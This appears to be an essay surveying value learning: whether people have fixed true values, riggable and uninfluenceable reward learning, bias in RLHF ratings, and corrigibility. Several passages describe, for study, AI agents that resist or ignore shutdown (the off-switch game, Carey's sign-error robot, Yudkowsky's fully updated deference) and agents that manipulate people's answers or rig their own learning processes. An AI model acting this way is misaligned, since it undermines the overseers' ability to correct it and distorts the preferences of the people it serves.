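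The alternative has a long history in philosophy. Roderick Firth, in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), analysed ethical statements as claims about how an ideal observer would react. This observer knows all the non-ethical facts, can vividly imagine them all at once, and is impartial and calm but otherwise normal. One could similarly define a person's true values as what they would want if they were fully informed and thinking clearly. Survey respondents idealized in this way would have both questions in mind from the start, so the order of the questions wouldn't matter.

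Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) applied a related idea to AI, proposing that an AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. Yudkowsky wrote about humanity as a whole, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the same reasoning can apply to one person. Under his proposal, the AI acts where these extrapolated wishes agree, so some disagreement would limit what it does without defeating the proposal.

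Such proposals draw on the fact that people who learn more often come to see their earlier answers as mistakes, and don't feel they have just swapped one arbitrary answer for another. If every reasonable way of informing and improving a person led to the same wishes, there would be a good case for calling those wishes the person's true values, even if the person had never had them.

Carroll and colleagues object that nobody can reach the ideal condition. A defender can reply that an AI only needs to predict what the person would want in that condition. But no one could check the prediction against a real case, and there might be no single correct prediction, since a person who learned the same facts in a different order might end up with different wishes. Armstrong notes that professional philosophers, who think about ethics far more than most people, have more consistent views, but that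 those views still seem to depend partly on chance. He therefore recommends studying how philosophers change their minds, without assuming that the process leads to one endpoint.

Someone also has to decide what counts as an improvement. Armstrong asks whether people's behaviour when drunk reveals their true values, and responds by asking whether you want it to, a decision people will probably make when sober. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, describes the general difficulty that judging one supposedly final value against another seems to require a further standard.

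### When both answers were right

Philosophers have also asked what someone should do when their values will later change. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. Knowing that his ideals may fade, he signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he later begs her to. If he does beg her, his earlier and later wishes are both real, and neither is a mistaken report of the other.

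L. A. Paul adds in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people sometimes can't consult their later values in advance. Becoming a parent, for example, may change what someone cares about most in a way they can't fully imagine beforehand. If they choose by their present values, they ignore the person they will become, but they don't yet know what that person will value.

Richard Pettigrew's answer in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) is to combine the values of a person's past, present and future selves as a weighted average. For example, suppose a young woman wants to be a poet and would score that life at 20, but after some years of it she would score it at −20. Both selves score an office job at 0. If the young self has weight w and the older self 1 − w, the poet's life scores

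20w − 20(1 − w) = 40w − 20,

which is above 0 only if w is more than ½. An AI could know both selves' scores exactly and still not know whether to encourage her, because the answer depends entirely on the weight.

People can change what they say they want without changing their values. Carroll and colleagues mention someone who turns down breakfast because they have just eaten. A single reward function that takes hunger into account covers both accepting breakfast when hungry and refusing it after eating. A rule of giving people whatever they want at the time would treat every change this way, but it judges each moment only by the preferences of the self at that moment and ignores what the person's other selves think of it. Carroll and colleagues therefore treat the rule as one of several possible answers to the question of which self's preferences count.

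The conflict can also exist at a single moment, as when a person on a diet wants cake and wishes they didn't. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes preferences as layered across time horizons and levels of abstraction, and points out that it is unclear which layer should have authority.

### True value as a useful fiction

John Wentworth and David Lorell defend the idea of true values without claiming that they are objects somewhere in the world. In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024), they begin with ordinary remarks, such as someone saying that they thought they wanted something but were disappointed when they got it. Such remarks make sense only if people can be wrong about their own values.

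Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the evidence for these beliefs comes from reward signals in the brain, such as enjoyment and disgust. A diner enjoys a dish called escamoles and concludes that it is good. The diner then learns that it is ant larvae, feels disgusted, and thinks less of it. Later the diner reflects that eating any insect would disgust them, so the disgust is weak evidence of what they value. They partly restore their first opinion. Scientists reason similarly when they discount a reading from an instrument with a known fault.

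Their *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* explains what these beliefs are about. Harry Potter doesn't exist, but readers can be right or wrong about him, because many pages and films are easier to describe as depictions of one boy. Similarly, a person's values are real to the extent that a consistent set of values compactly describes their reward signals. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the signals might not fit any such description, in which case the sceptic would be right.

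This account distinguishes a change in values from a discovery about them. Ageing and pregnancy alter people's reward signals over long periods, so it makes sense to say that their values have changed. Someone who thinks they want power by any means, then recoils when they have to hurt others to get it, has probably learned something that was already true of them. Wentworth and Lorell compare the rush from a drug to a fault in a television, which changes the picture without changing what the programme is about.

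One reader of the post raised the case of a child whose peers are devoted to hard work and who comes to find dutiful work rewarding. With different parents, the same child might have come to love puzzles. Each upbringing could produce perfectly consistent signals, so compactness doesn't show whether either influence was good. Another reader objected that some people who take a drug say they love it and don't regard the feeling as a fault.

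Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't apply directly, because it concerns behaviour, while Wentworth and Lorell use signals from inside the brain. But Wentworth and Lorell assume that enjoyment is evidence for a value rather than against it. Hardly anyone would dispute that assumption, though it is still normative.

Wentworth and Lorell's position is closer to Armstrong's than it first appears, because both allow that a person may have real values on some matters and none on others. For the survey respondents, Wentworth and Lorell would look for a consistent set of values behind the signals, while Armstrong expects that they would find little for most respondents.

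### A reward function for every standard

Suppose someone has chosen a standard, U, that scores every complete history of what happens to a person, including how the person's preferences change. Carroll and colleagues proved that there is then always an ordinary decision problem, with a single unchanging reward function, in which the best policies are exactly those that are best by U.

The proof constructs this problem by expanding the state of the world to include a record of everything that has happened so far. It then sets the reward to 0 at every step except the last, where the reward is U's score for the whole history. The rewards along any history therefore add up to its score under U. In the example of the poet, the AI would receive nothing until the end of the woman's life, then 40w − 20 if she had been a poet and 0 if she had worked in an office.

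Changing preferences don't prevent anyone from writing down a single, fixed reward function. But the theorem takes w as given and holds for every choice of it, so it gives no reason to think that any of the resulting functions is the person's true one. It also requires a score for every history, which someone with a preferential gap may be unable to give.

Carroll and colleagues argue that the choice of U can't come from the mathematics either. In one of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He doesn't want it to, but if it does, he will come to believe them and want to see more. In another, an AI trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired and scrolling on the couch. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she has exercised she will be glad of it and want more. The two cases have the same structure and the same numbers, so any rule that uses only those must treat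 them alike. Yet many people would favor Bob's original preferences and Diana's later ones.

Others might say that the trainer should respect Diana's wish to be left alone. A more detailed model could also record that Bob has come to hold false beliefs and Diana has not. Someone would still have to decide that this difference matters, and how much.

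## Whether the safety results need a fixed true value

If people have no single true value, the designs described so far don't all fail. Each design comes with two claims: that the agent has no incentive to tamper with its reward function or people's feedback, and that it does what the person wants. The first can be true when the second is false. For example, a TI-ignoring agent that starts out rewarding rocks and never happens to meet the user has no incentive to tamper with anything, but it fills the goal area with rocks even if the user wants something else.

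Everitt and colleagues prove results only about the first claim. They acknowledge that their designs don't settle how to specify a good reward function. They also agree with the philosopher Iason Gabriel that very capable systems should ultimately follow moral principles. They describe their restriction to "a fixed, intended task" as a simplification, and dropping it affects some designs much more than others.

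### What each claim assumes

| Design | The agent has no incentive to tamper if | It also does what the person wants if |
|---|---|---|
| Current-RF optimization | there is a definite reward function when the agent plans | that function is the right one |
| Direct learning | there is a fixed fact about what the person wants, which the agent can't influence | the designer's model of how feedback relates to that fact is accurate |
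| Counterfactual reward function | there is a definite fact about which reward function the baseline policy would have led to | that function is the right one |

All three designs also need some version of the earlier assumptions that the reward function or feedback is private, state-based and, in most cases, uninformative.

The proof for current-RF agents holds even if the user chose the reward function at random. Direct learning and counterfactual reward functions rely instead on a latent variable that the agent can't influence. Everitt and colleagues point out that such variables are harder to specify and require more computation, but that using them avoids the time-inconsistency of current-RF agents.

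For a direct learner, the latent variable is Θ∗, what the person wants. If nothing in the world corresponds to Θ∗, the feedback isn't evidence of anything. A designer could still build the agent, because the program only needs a list of possible reward functions and a probability for each. The agent would plan as if one of them were true. But if it also learned to predict people's actual responses, it might find that these depended on its own behaviour in ways that no single fact could explain.

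In *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, the fixed fact can be any outside fact the agent doesn't control, so it doesn't strictly have to be a human value. Armstrong gives an example in *Learning and manipulating learning* (2020). An AI meets two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. It asks one of them whether people prefer cake or death, and takes the answer as true. If the guard says "cake", the AI has learned that either the guard is truthful and people prefer cake, or the guard is lying and people prefer death. Armstrong counts this as proper learning, although the AI will serve cake in both cases.

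A counterfactual design needs only for there to be a fact about what the person would have said under the baseline policy, but this is still a substantial assumption. We can reasonably assume that a thermometer would have shown a particular temperature if someone had looked at it. But if a parent has never thought about their child's career, there may be no fact about what they would have said if the child had asked.

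The second claim needs some standard of correctness in every design. Armstrong's *Reward function learning* (2018) points out that a process can be uninfluenceable but useless. It might never learn anything, or it might learn what an adult wants and do the opposite. In another of Armstrong's examples, the process asks an infant who answers at random. A reader of *Learning and manipulating learning* raised a more worrying case, in which an agent's reward function counts its teacher's smiles. The agent can't change that function, but it has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling.

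The standard could be a written instruction or the person's own verdict a year later, so it need not be a hidden fact about them, but someone has to supply it. In the gridworlds, the researchers supplied it by stipulating that the user wants diamonds or that the mother is right. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) says that alignment methods used for real systems also rely on a stationary target. Some fix a particular set of values, while personalised assistants aim at the preferences they infer the user has now.

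### Parents who may disagree

Armstrong and colleagues use the example of the child choosing a career to show how learning can fail to correspond to any fixed fact. The child again adopts the career named by the first parent they ask, but this time considers four worlds equally likely. In BB both parents would say "banker", in DD both would say "doctor", in BD the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", and in DB the mother would say "doctor" and the father "banker".

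Whichever parent the child plans to ask, the chance of hearing "banker" is ½, so the child can't shift the expected result and the process is unriggable. To be uninfluenceable as well, the process would need a rule that gives the probability that banking is the right career in each of the four worlds. A short proof shows that no such rule exists.

Suppose the child asks the mother and hears "banker". Only BB and BD remain, and they are equally likely. The child is now certain that banking is right, so the rule's probabilities for banking in BB and BD must average 1. No probability can be higher than 1, so both must equal 1, which means banking is certainly right in BD.

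Now suppose the child asks the father and hears "doctor". Only BD and DD remain possible, and the child is certain that medicine is right. By the same reasoning, medicine must certainly be right in BD. This contradicts the first result, so no such rule can exist.

In BD, both parents have definite, fixed answers, but these don't determine which career is right when the parents differ. The child determines that by choosing whom to ask. A designer could remove the contradiction by declaring that only the mother's answer counts, but this would be a different process, in which the father's answer would teach the child nothing because it is independent of the mother's.

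### Inventing a true value

Armstrong and colleagues also proved a theorem that seems to support the idea of a fixed fact. For every unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one that predicts the same observations and has the same average reward function after every history, so the best policies are also the same. The uninfluenceable process can use a larger set of possible worlds and different reward functions from the original.

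In the parents example, the original four worlds are enough. Before asking anyone, the child's reward function is ½ banker + ½ doctor. Hearing "banker" turns it into the banker function, which adds ½ banker and subtracts ½ doctor. To find the reward function for a world, the construction starts with the half-and-half function and adds the changes that both parents' answers would cause, even though the child will hear only one of them. In BB, this gives

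(½ + ½ + ½) banker + (½ − ½ − ½) doctor = 3/2 banker − ½ doctor.

In BD and DB, the two changes cancel out. With the gridworld's rewards of 10 for reaching the money under the banker function and 1 for reaching the stethoscope under the doctor function, and ignoring the cost of each step, the results are:

| World | Reward function | Value of the money | Value of the stethoscope |
|---|---|---|---|
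| BB | 3/2 banker − ½ doctor | 15 | −0.5 |
| BD or DB | ½ banker + ½ doctor | 5 | 0.5 |
| DD | 3/2 doctor − ½ banker | −5 | 1.5 |

If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", BB and BD are equally likely. The money is then worth (15 + 5) ÷ 2 = 10 on average and the stethoscope is worth 0, the same values as under the banker function. The averages in the other three conversations also match the corresponding function.

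No parent stated any of these reward functions. In DD, both parents said "doctor", but the constructed function makes taking the money five points worse than getting nothing. In BB, the constructed function penalises the child for picking up a stethoscope.

The construction isn't unique either. Armstrong and colleagues give an alternative with twice the banker function in BB, twice the doctor function in DD, and no reward in BD or DB. More generally, BD and DB can have any reward function X, provided that BB has 2 × banker − X and DD has 2 × doctor − X. The X terms cancel whenever the child averages over the two remaining worlds, so the child would behave the same way even if X rewarded collecting string. But no choice of X makes every world's function an ordinary mixture of the two careers, because of the same contradiction as before: BB would need X to be the banker function and DD would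 need it to be the doctor function.

The construction becomes stranger if both parents write down their answers, the child chooses which parent to follow, and both notes are then revealed. The child now knows which of the four worlds is real and has nothing left to average over. In BD, following the mother leads to banking and following the father leads to medicine, even though the notes are the same. The theorem still holds, but only if the child also considers twelve impossible worlds in which choosing a parent changes what the parents have already written. All sixteen worlds are equally likely, and the child's predictions remain correct because the impossible worlds' effects cancel.

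So the theorem shows only that we can always describe an unriggable agent as if it were learning a true value, not that the agent has found one. But the guarantee that an unriggable agent never sacrifices reward with certainty holds even if there is no true value.

### The ghost and the diary

In *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* (2021), Armstrong offers a simpler way to supply the missing fact. Suppose a ghost has an opinion about the child's career. Once the child has chosen a parent to ask, the ghost possesses that parent and gives its own answer. There are only two worlds, one for each opinion the ghost might hold, and the learning is uninfluenceable. The child has the same chance of hearing each answer from each parent as before, so the child can't tell from a single conversation whether there is a ghost.

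The difference matters when the child learns more before asking. Suppose there is no ghost and the child reads in the mother's diary that she would say "banker". Asking her now leads to banking for certain, while the father is still equally likely to say either, so the process has become riggable. In the gridworld, the child would expect 9.5 from asking the mother and 5.2 from asking the father. If the diary showed that she would say "doctor", the child could avoid her and still expect 5.2 from asking the father.

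Reading the ghost's diary would not give the child this choice, because it would equally change what the child expects to hear from each parent. Armstrong concludes that a process must be uninfluenceable if it is unriggable and stays unriggable when the agent gets more true information. Parents who had agreed on an answer beforehand would be an ordinary equivalent of the ghost.

This limits how much unriggability can reassure us when there is no underlying fact. In the example, unriggability depends on the child knowing no more about one parent than about the other. A capable assistant will probably know a lot about people before it asks them anything, and this knowledge may help it choose the question that gets the answer it prefers.

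### Scoring the experiment by the father

In Armstrong and colleagues' gridworld experiment with these four worlds, the standard agent asked the father and the comparison agent asked the mother. The comparison agent scored about twice as high, but only because the scoring treated the mother's answers as correct.

If the father is right instead, the standard agent earns the full 5.2 it expects. The comparison agent still follows the mother. It averages 5.0 when the parents agree, but when they disagree it pursues the wrong career and only pays the cost of five steps, for a score of −0.5. Its overall average is therefore

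(5.0 − 0.5) ÷ 2 = 2.25.

| Agent | If the mother is right | If the father is right |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: asks the father | 2.45 | 5.2 |
| Comparison: asks the mother | 5.0 | 2.25 |
| Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | 4.9 |

Armstrong and colleagues report only the first two scores in the mother's column. The father's column and the last row are new calculations from their published rewards.

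If there is a probability p that the mother is the right parent to follow, the comparison agent averages 2.25 + 2.75p and the standard agent averages 5.2 − 2.75p. The comparison agent does better only if p is above about 0.54. It does better than taking the money without asking only if p is above about 0.96. (Banking pays so much more than medicine here that following the wrong parent's advice can be costly.)

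Some of the other results don't depend on which parent is right. When the standard agent went out of its way to ask the mother a question whose answer it already knew, it lost reward under both reward functions. This waste is a fault even if there is no true value, unlike choosing the wrong parent, which is a fault only if one of them is right.

### When people can change the process

The parents in these examples answer once and never change their answers. Real users may want to correct an AI system after it has started work, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will "almost certainly be riggable". Suppose the owner of a household robot can switch its job from cooking to cleaning. The owner is more likely to switch after a burnt dinner, and less likely if the robot keeps out of the way, so the robot can shift its expected reward function.

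A change of mind doesn't cause this problem if the agent has no effect on it. If someone's preference will switch to cleaning next month whatever the robot does, that change is a fact about the world, and an uninfluenceable process can account for it from the start. The problem arises when the agent's behaviour affects whether the person changes their mind, which is hard to avoid if they spend much time together.

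Armstrong and colleagues also give an algebraic method for making any riggable process unriggable. Their example shows how this can work against someone who changes their mind. An agent can either keep reward function R or take an action that makes R and another function, R′, equally likely. We can think of the action as asking a person who might name either function. If the baseline policy is to keep R, then the expected reward function must still be R when the agent asks. The method therefore turns the answer "R" into 3/2 R − ½ R′ and the answer "R′" into ½ R + ½ R′, so a person who asks for R′ gets a function that is only half R′.

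The same algebra works for other probabilities. If the person has a probability q of asking for R′, the agent responds to that request with

q × R + (1 − q) × R′.

The agent acts less on a request when the request is more predictable. The function is nine-tenths R′ when q is 0.1, but only one-tenth R′ when q is 0.9.

This problem doesn't arise if asking is the baseline. The agent then accepts the answer it gets, and if it never asks, it gives R′ a weight of q. But the designers have to decide in advance which conversation will count, and a person who changes their mind later is in the same position as before.

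Under Everitt and colleagues' TI-ignoring safeguard for learning processes, the process is riggable, but the agent has no reason to rig it. The safeguard doesn't require a fixed true value, though it has the same gaps as other TI-ignoring designs when people's behaviour affects the reward.

Armstrong and a reader debated a similar idea in the comments on *Reward function learning*. Armstrong argued that when an AI asks someone about their preferences, the AI learns about the person, the person learns about themselves, and the person forms preferences they didn't have before. He thinks the last effect is essential because people's preferences are so incomplete and contradictory, but it is also how an AI could manipulate them. The reader replied that the AI doesn't need to forecast that effect. It can act on its current best guess about people's values and stay open to whatever changes they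 make.

If *Constructive Alignment* is right that the object of alignment is "neither fixed nor exogenous", meaning that it partly comes from people's dealings with the AI, then strict uninfluenceability may be too strong a requirement. Armstrong suggests accepting a little rigging in return for other benefits, and he and his colleagues hope for processes that are almost unriggable but easier to modify. However, a measure of rigging wouldn't show whether a particular change was welcome. An assistant can shift the expected reward function by the same amount whether it gives someone a good reason to reconsider or wears them down. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in people's moral preferences, such as those that come from forming a more considered view, from changes an AI should ignore, and argues that developers need to understand what caused a change before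 they can respond to it.

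## What a value learner does when answers depend on how the question is put

A value learner treats people's answers as evidence about something it can't see directly, much as a robot treats a camera image. A robot misled by its camera will often discover the error if it keeps looking, but an agent that misreads people's answers may never get the chance to discover its mistake.

### Beliefs about diamonds and beliefs about wishes

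Hibbard's remedy for the fake diamonds in the gridworld is to base rewards on the agent's beliefs. This works because the agent has to track the real diamonds to predict what it will see. A false belief about a diamond will sooner or later cause a wrong prediction, for example when the agent tries to push one that isn't there.

In Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions*, the agent first finds the most probable model of its environment, given everything it has done and seen. It then works out utility from the state of things in that model. If it is unsure whether some fact s holds, it uses

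P(s is true) × (utility if s is true) + P(s is false) × (utility if s is false).

If an agent sticks a fake diamond on its own lens, that doesn't make a real one more probable, because the agent's record includes what it did. Hibbard compares this to how he thinks about his dogs. He can't see or hear them, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges them reasonably happy. He cares how they are really doing, so he has a motive to avoid anything that would mislead him about them.

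Designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they can only describe the things they care about and leave the agent to match each description to part of the model. A description of a person might include a name, an address and photographs. Hibbard accepts that a description may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching.

The agent would also have to find something in its model of the person that fits the description "what this person wants." But the model that best predicts the person's answers might include the wording of the question, the previous question and the person's mood, and nothing that fits. Even if something does fit, the agent can't confirm the match the way it can confirm a diamond's position, because it never observes what the person really wants.

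### Two ways of asking about a career

In an invented example, an agent has to learn whether someone wants to be a banker or a doctor. It can ask a question that mentions house prices or one that mentions sick children. The person answers "banker" 80 per cent of the time to the first question and 20 per cent of the time to the second.

The designer doesn't know this and assumes that people state their true value 80 per cent of the time, however the agent words the question. Each "banker" answer then multiplies the odds of banking by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, and each "doctor" answer divides them by 4. Suppose the agent starts with even odds, asks ten times in the first wording and hears "banker" eight times. The odds are now 4⁸ ÷ 4² = 4,096 to 1 for banking. Ten questions in the second wording would typically give 4,096 to 1 for medicine. Neither set of answers looks suspicious, because the designer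 expects eight out of ten answers to state the true value.

Suppose the designer then learns about the wording and decides that it alone causes the answers. The agent now predicts the answers as well as anyone could, but it learns nothing about value from them, because the probability of each answer doesn't depend on what the person wants. Its odds therefore stay even. With the earlier gridworld's rewards of 10 for the money and 1 for the stethoscope, the money is worth 5 on average and the stethoscope 0.5. The agent takes the money, and would do so unless it had started out more than 10/11 sure that the person wanted medicine. If the designer had happened to give the stethoscope a reward of 20, the agent would have fetched the stethoscope instead.

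The designer could make other assumptions. Suppose the agent asks the question ten times in each wording and gets the answer "banker" eight times with the first wording and twice with the second.

| What the designer assumes | The agent's final odds |
|---|---|
| People state their true value 80% of the time in both wordings | even |
| Only the first wording reveals value; under the second, everyone says "banker" 20% of the time | 4,096 to 1 for banking |
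| Only the second wording reveals value; under the first, everyone says "banker" 80% of the time | 4,096 to 1 for medicine |
| Neither wording reveals value | even |

The agent could notice that the first assumption is wrong, because it predicts an 80–20 split overall and the agent gets 50–50. The other three all fit the answers exactly, so the agent can't tell which is right by asking more questions. This is a small example of Armstrong and Mindermann's result that you can't separate what people want from how they go wrong by looking at behaviour alone.

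A more careful designer might let answers depend on both the person's value and the wording. Suppose people who want banking answer "banker" 90 per cent of the time under the first wording and 30 per cent under the second, while people who want medicine give that answer 70 and 10 per cent of the time. The same twenty answers then leave the odds between banking and medicine even. If the person had said "banker" nine times under the first wording and three times under the second, the odds would be about 15 to 1 for banking. This seems a sensible way to detect a real preference, but it assumes that the two wordings are equally biased in opposite directions, and the designer can't learn that from counting answers.

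### Learning when every hypothesis is wrong

If one of a Bayesian learner's hypotheses is true, enough evidence will lead the learner to it under fairly general conditions. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that when none of the hypotheses is true, the learner's probabilities still concentrate on a limited set of them under certain conditions. The set can contain more than one hypothesis, and the learner need not settle on any of them.

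The surviving hypotheses are those that predict the data least badly. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, measure this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average difference between the log probability of the data under the truth and under the hypothesis. The hypothesis that best predicts people's answers may not be the one that best describes what they want.

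Under the designer's first assumption, the agent has only two hypotheses, which predict that the person will say "banker" 80 per cent or 20 per cent of the time. If 60 per cent of the questions use the first wording, the person actually says "banker" 56 per cent of the time. Both hypotheses are wrong, but 80 is closer. After 100 questions, "banker" will typically be 12 answers ahead, which gives odds of 4¹², or about 17 million to 1, in favour of banking. The agent would be just as sure of medicine if only 40 per cent of the questions used the first wording, so its confidence reflects only which wording came up more often.

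With an even mix, the two hypotheses are equally far from the truth, but chance will usually put one answer ahead. More than a third of the time, the lead after 100 questions is 8 or more, which makes the odds at least 65,536 to 1. Later answers can reverse the lead, so the agent may go from near-certainty about banking to near-certainty about medicine, and back, without ever settling.

An agent that talks to people also chooses its questions. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) extends this theory to learners whose actions affect their evidence. It finds that their beliefs can be wrong in ways that depend on those actions, even if they never stop experimenting. If the agent in the example always mentions house prices, it will become sure of banking. As with flattery, it has a motive to do this only if it learns how wording affects people but still interprets their answers by the designer's rule.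 It can then pick the wording that leads to the reward of 10.

### What people's ratings contain

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model with a reward model built from people's ratings. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many of these ratings don't express a preference. They cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. In two collections of ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistencies leaned systematically in particular directions. When they left out the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

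They think that someone who chooses A over B in 75 per cent of contexts may well have a weak preference for A, and that training on it can be reasonable. But the same 75 per cent could come from someone with no view, or from a feature such as the order of the options. They recommend repeating questions in later sessions and in equivalent wordings. That would expose the problem in the career example, though it wouldn't show which career to serve. It also wouldn't detect a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" while others take it to mean "emotionally supportive".

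Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried the reverse, making people's answers fit the designer's model. Their participants compared short stretches of a vehicle's journey, in which it lost a point for each move and gained points for coins and for reaching a goal. Some learning algorithms assume that people prefer the stretch with more points, and others that they prefer the one with better decisions. Changing just the question brought answers closer to the assumed model, but the effect was significant only in some settings. Training people worked better, but in a follow-up on a new task it failed for one of the models, perhaps because the participants were tired.

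This is a promising way to make feedback reflect a person's values more accurately when they have a value to report, as they did in the vehicle task. The researchers assume throughout that the person's reward function stays the same. But if someone has no settled view, an interface that produces orderly answers will only make that harder to notice.

Developers can also correct for particular biases once they know about them. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes reward models built from an explicit list of criteria. The researchers had the models score the same text after a user said they liked or disliked it. Penalizing this bias narrowed the gap between the scores in all three models tested, though some sensitivity to the user's opinion remained. Someone also had to decide that the user's stated opinion was a distortion. That seems right when the question is how good an essay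 is, but it is less obvious when the question is whether the user will enjoy it.

Reward models can also have framing effects. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found that asking for the worst response didn't simply reverse the scores from asking for the best one. Raters are usually asked only which response is better, so their answers may not show what they most want to avoid.

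Small errors matter more once a system trains against them. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes the learned reward as

αq + (1 − α)s,

where q is how acceptable a response really is, s is some irrelevant feature that raters happened to reward, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Training raises the probability of responses with high s as well as high q. In one example it lowers the true rate of acceptable responses, even though the reward had seemed to predict acceptability well. If answers reflect only the wording, α is 0 and there is nothing but s to optimise.

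### When a robot should obey

People might accept some mistakes in value learning if they could switch the agent off. In the off-switch game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a robot has an incentive to let a person switch it off if it is uncertain what the person wants and the person is competent enough to tell it.

Very little unreliability can be enough to remove that incentive. In an example from Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book Alice a hotel. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking at once is worth 40. If Alice's reply always matches her preference, asking first is worth 40.5. If her reply is the wrong way round with probability ε, asking is worth

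40.5 − 41ε,

so Rob should book without asking once ε is above about 1.2 per cent. At the 20 per cent error rate from the career example, asking is worth only 32.3. Rob could still listen to Alice, but would book the hotel whatever she said.

Neth grants that Rob can reasonably ignore such an unreliable signal if Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable, but the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to get those beliefs right. Even if the person is perfectly rational, a robot with private information will sometimes avoid shutdown, as Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) found in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*.

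Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argue in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that robots should sometimes disobey. They compare a robot that follows every order with one that uses orders to infer what the person wants. If the second robot's model is right, the best version of it does at least as well on average as the first, and does better unless the person is perfectly rational. They then gave robots wrong models of what people care about. Robots whose models left something out obeyed less than they should have, and people could be better off with a robot that simply obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, but still did better than simply obedient ones. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err towards including more features in the model.

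They also suggest that the robot obey for a trial period, such as the first ten orders, and check whether its model fits them. If the model doesn't fit, the robot keeps obeying.

Carey (2017) objects in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a broken model can pass a test of prediction. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) In his example, a robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one, so it treats them as the same action. It correctly predicts that the person will choose "that action" every time, then takes the bad one forever. Similarly, an agent tested only with the first wording of the career question would pass.

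Carey also shows that a single wrong sign can make a robot ignore a shutdown order. The robot can take a risky action worth 2 − 52θ to the person or a safe one worth 1, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. One time in ten, the programmers have typed a plus instead of the minus. The faulty robot values the risky action at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so nothing it could learn about θ would make it choose the safe action or obey a shutdown order. In 5 per cent of games, the sign is wrong and θ is 1, so the person loses 50. These losses lower the average by 2.5, more than the other games can make up, since none of them is worth more than 2.

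### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that uncertainty fails to make an agent accept shutdown even without a slip of this kind. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), which reports his exchange with Stuart Russell, gives the example of an AI that thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, someone rushes to switch it off, which is good evidence that people don't want them. The AI expects to do better by letting people take over than by guessing between the other two, but better still by staying on, finding out which is right and making that. Once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer, and if it foresees this, it has a reason to resist now. People then can't stop it even if they actually want none of the three.

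Russell replied that this could happen only if the designers had given every other possibility a probability of zero, and that an AI with broad initial beliefs would act cautiously, ask permission and go on learning. He argued that if the truth were missing but something within 0.1 per cent of it were included, people would still get at least 99.9 per cent of the benefit. Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops asking when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He also doubts that anyone can state a learning rule that ends up near human values. According to the article, the crux is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct.

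If people have a fixed value and the AI's initial beliefs include it, Russell has the stronger argument. The AI would refuse shutdown only when shutdown was probably bad for people by their own standards. His position is harder to defend when people's answers depend on wording. Suppose the career agent follows the advice to consider more hypotheses and gives equal weight to the last three assumptions in the table. After the twenty answers, its odds are exactly even. The remaining hypotheses all predict the same future answers, so it expects to learn nothing by asking again. Although it is as uncertain as it could be about the person's value, it takes the money without asking. So lasting uncertainty isn't enough to make an agent defer, because the agent must also expect to learn something from people.

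A defender of value learning can say that someone lunging for an off switch is better evidence of what they want than their answer to a question about careers, because few people's wish to stop a machine that is hurting them depends on how it described its plans. This seems right, and it suggests that value learners will defer most reliably over immediate and obvious harms. People have less protection when an assistant is gradually steering their careers, because whether they object may depend on how the assistant presents the matter.

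Some work from 2025 and 2026 looks for guarantees that survive imperfect learning. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a bound on the probability, P, that an assistant's first move is to act, or to switch itself off, without asking:

P × Δ ≤ c + 4e.

Here Δ is how much better it is to ask, c is how far the assistant falls short of the best policy, and e is the largest error in its learned utility function. If Δ is 1 and both c and e are 0.01, P is at most 5 per cent. The bound allows for mistakes, but e is defined only if there is a correct utility function. *The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses a different possibility, attributing to Christiano the idea that training could reward deference directly and make it a stable habit. Deference would then not depend on what the agent inferred about anyone's values, though the habit might fail in situations unlike those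 in training.

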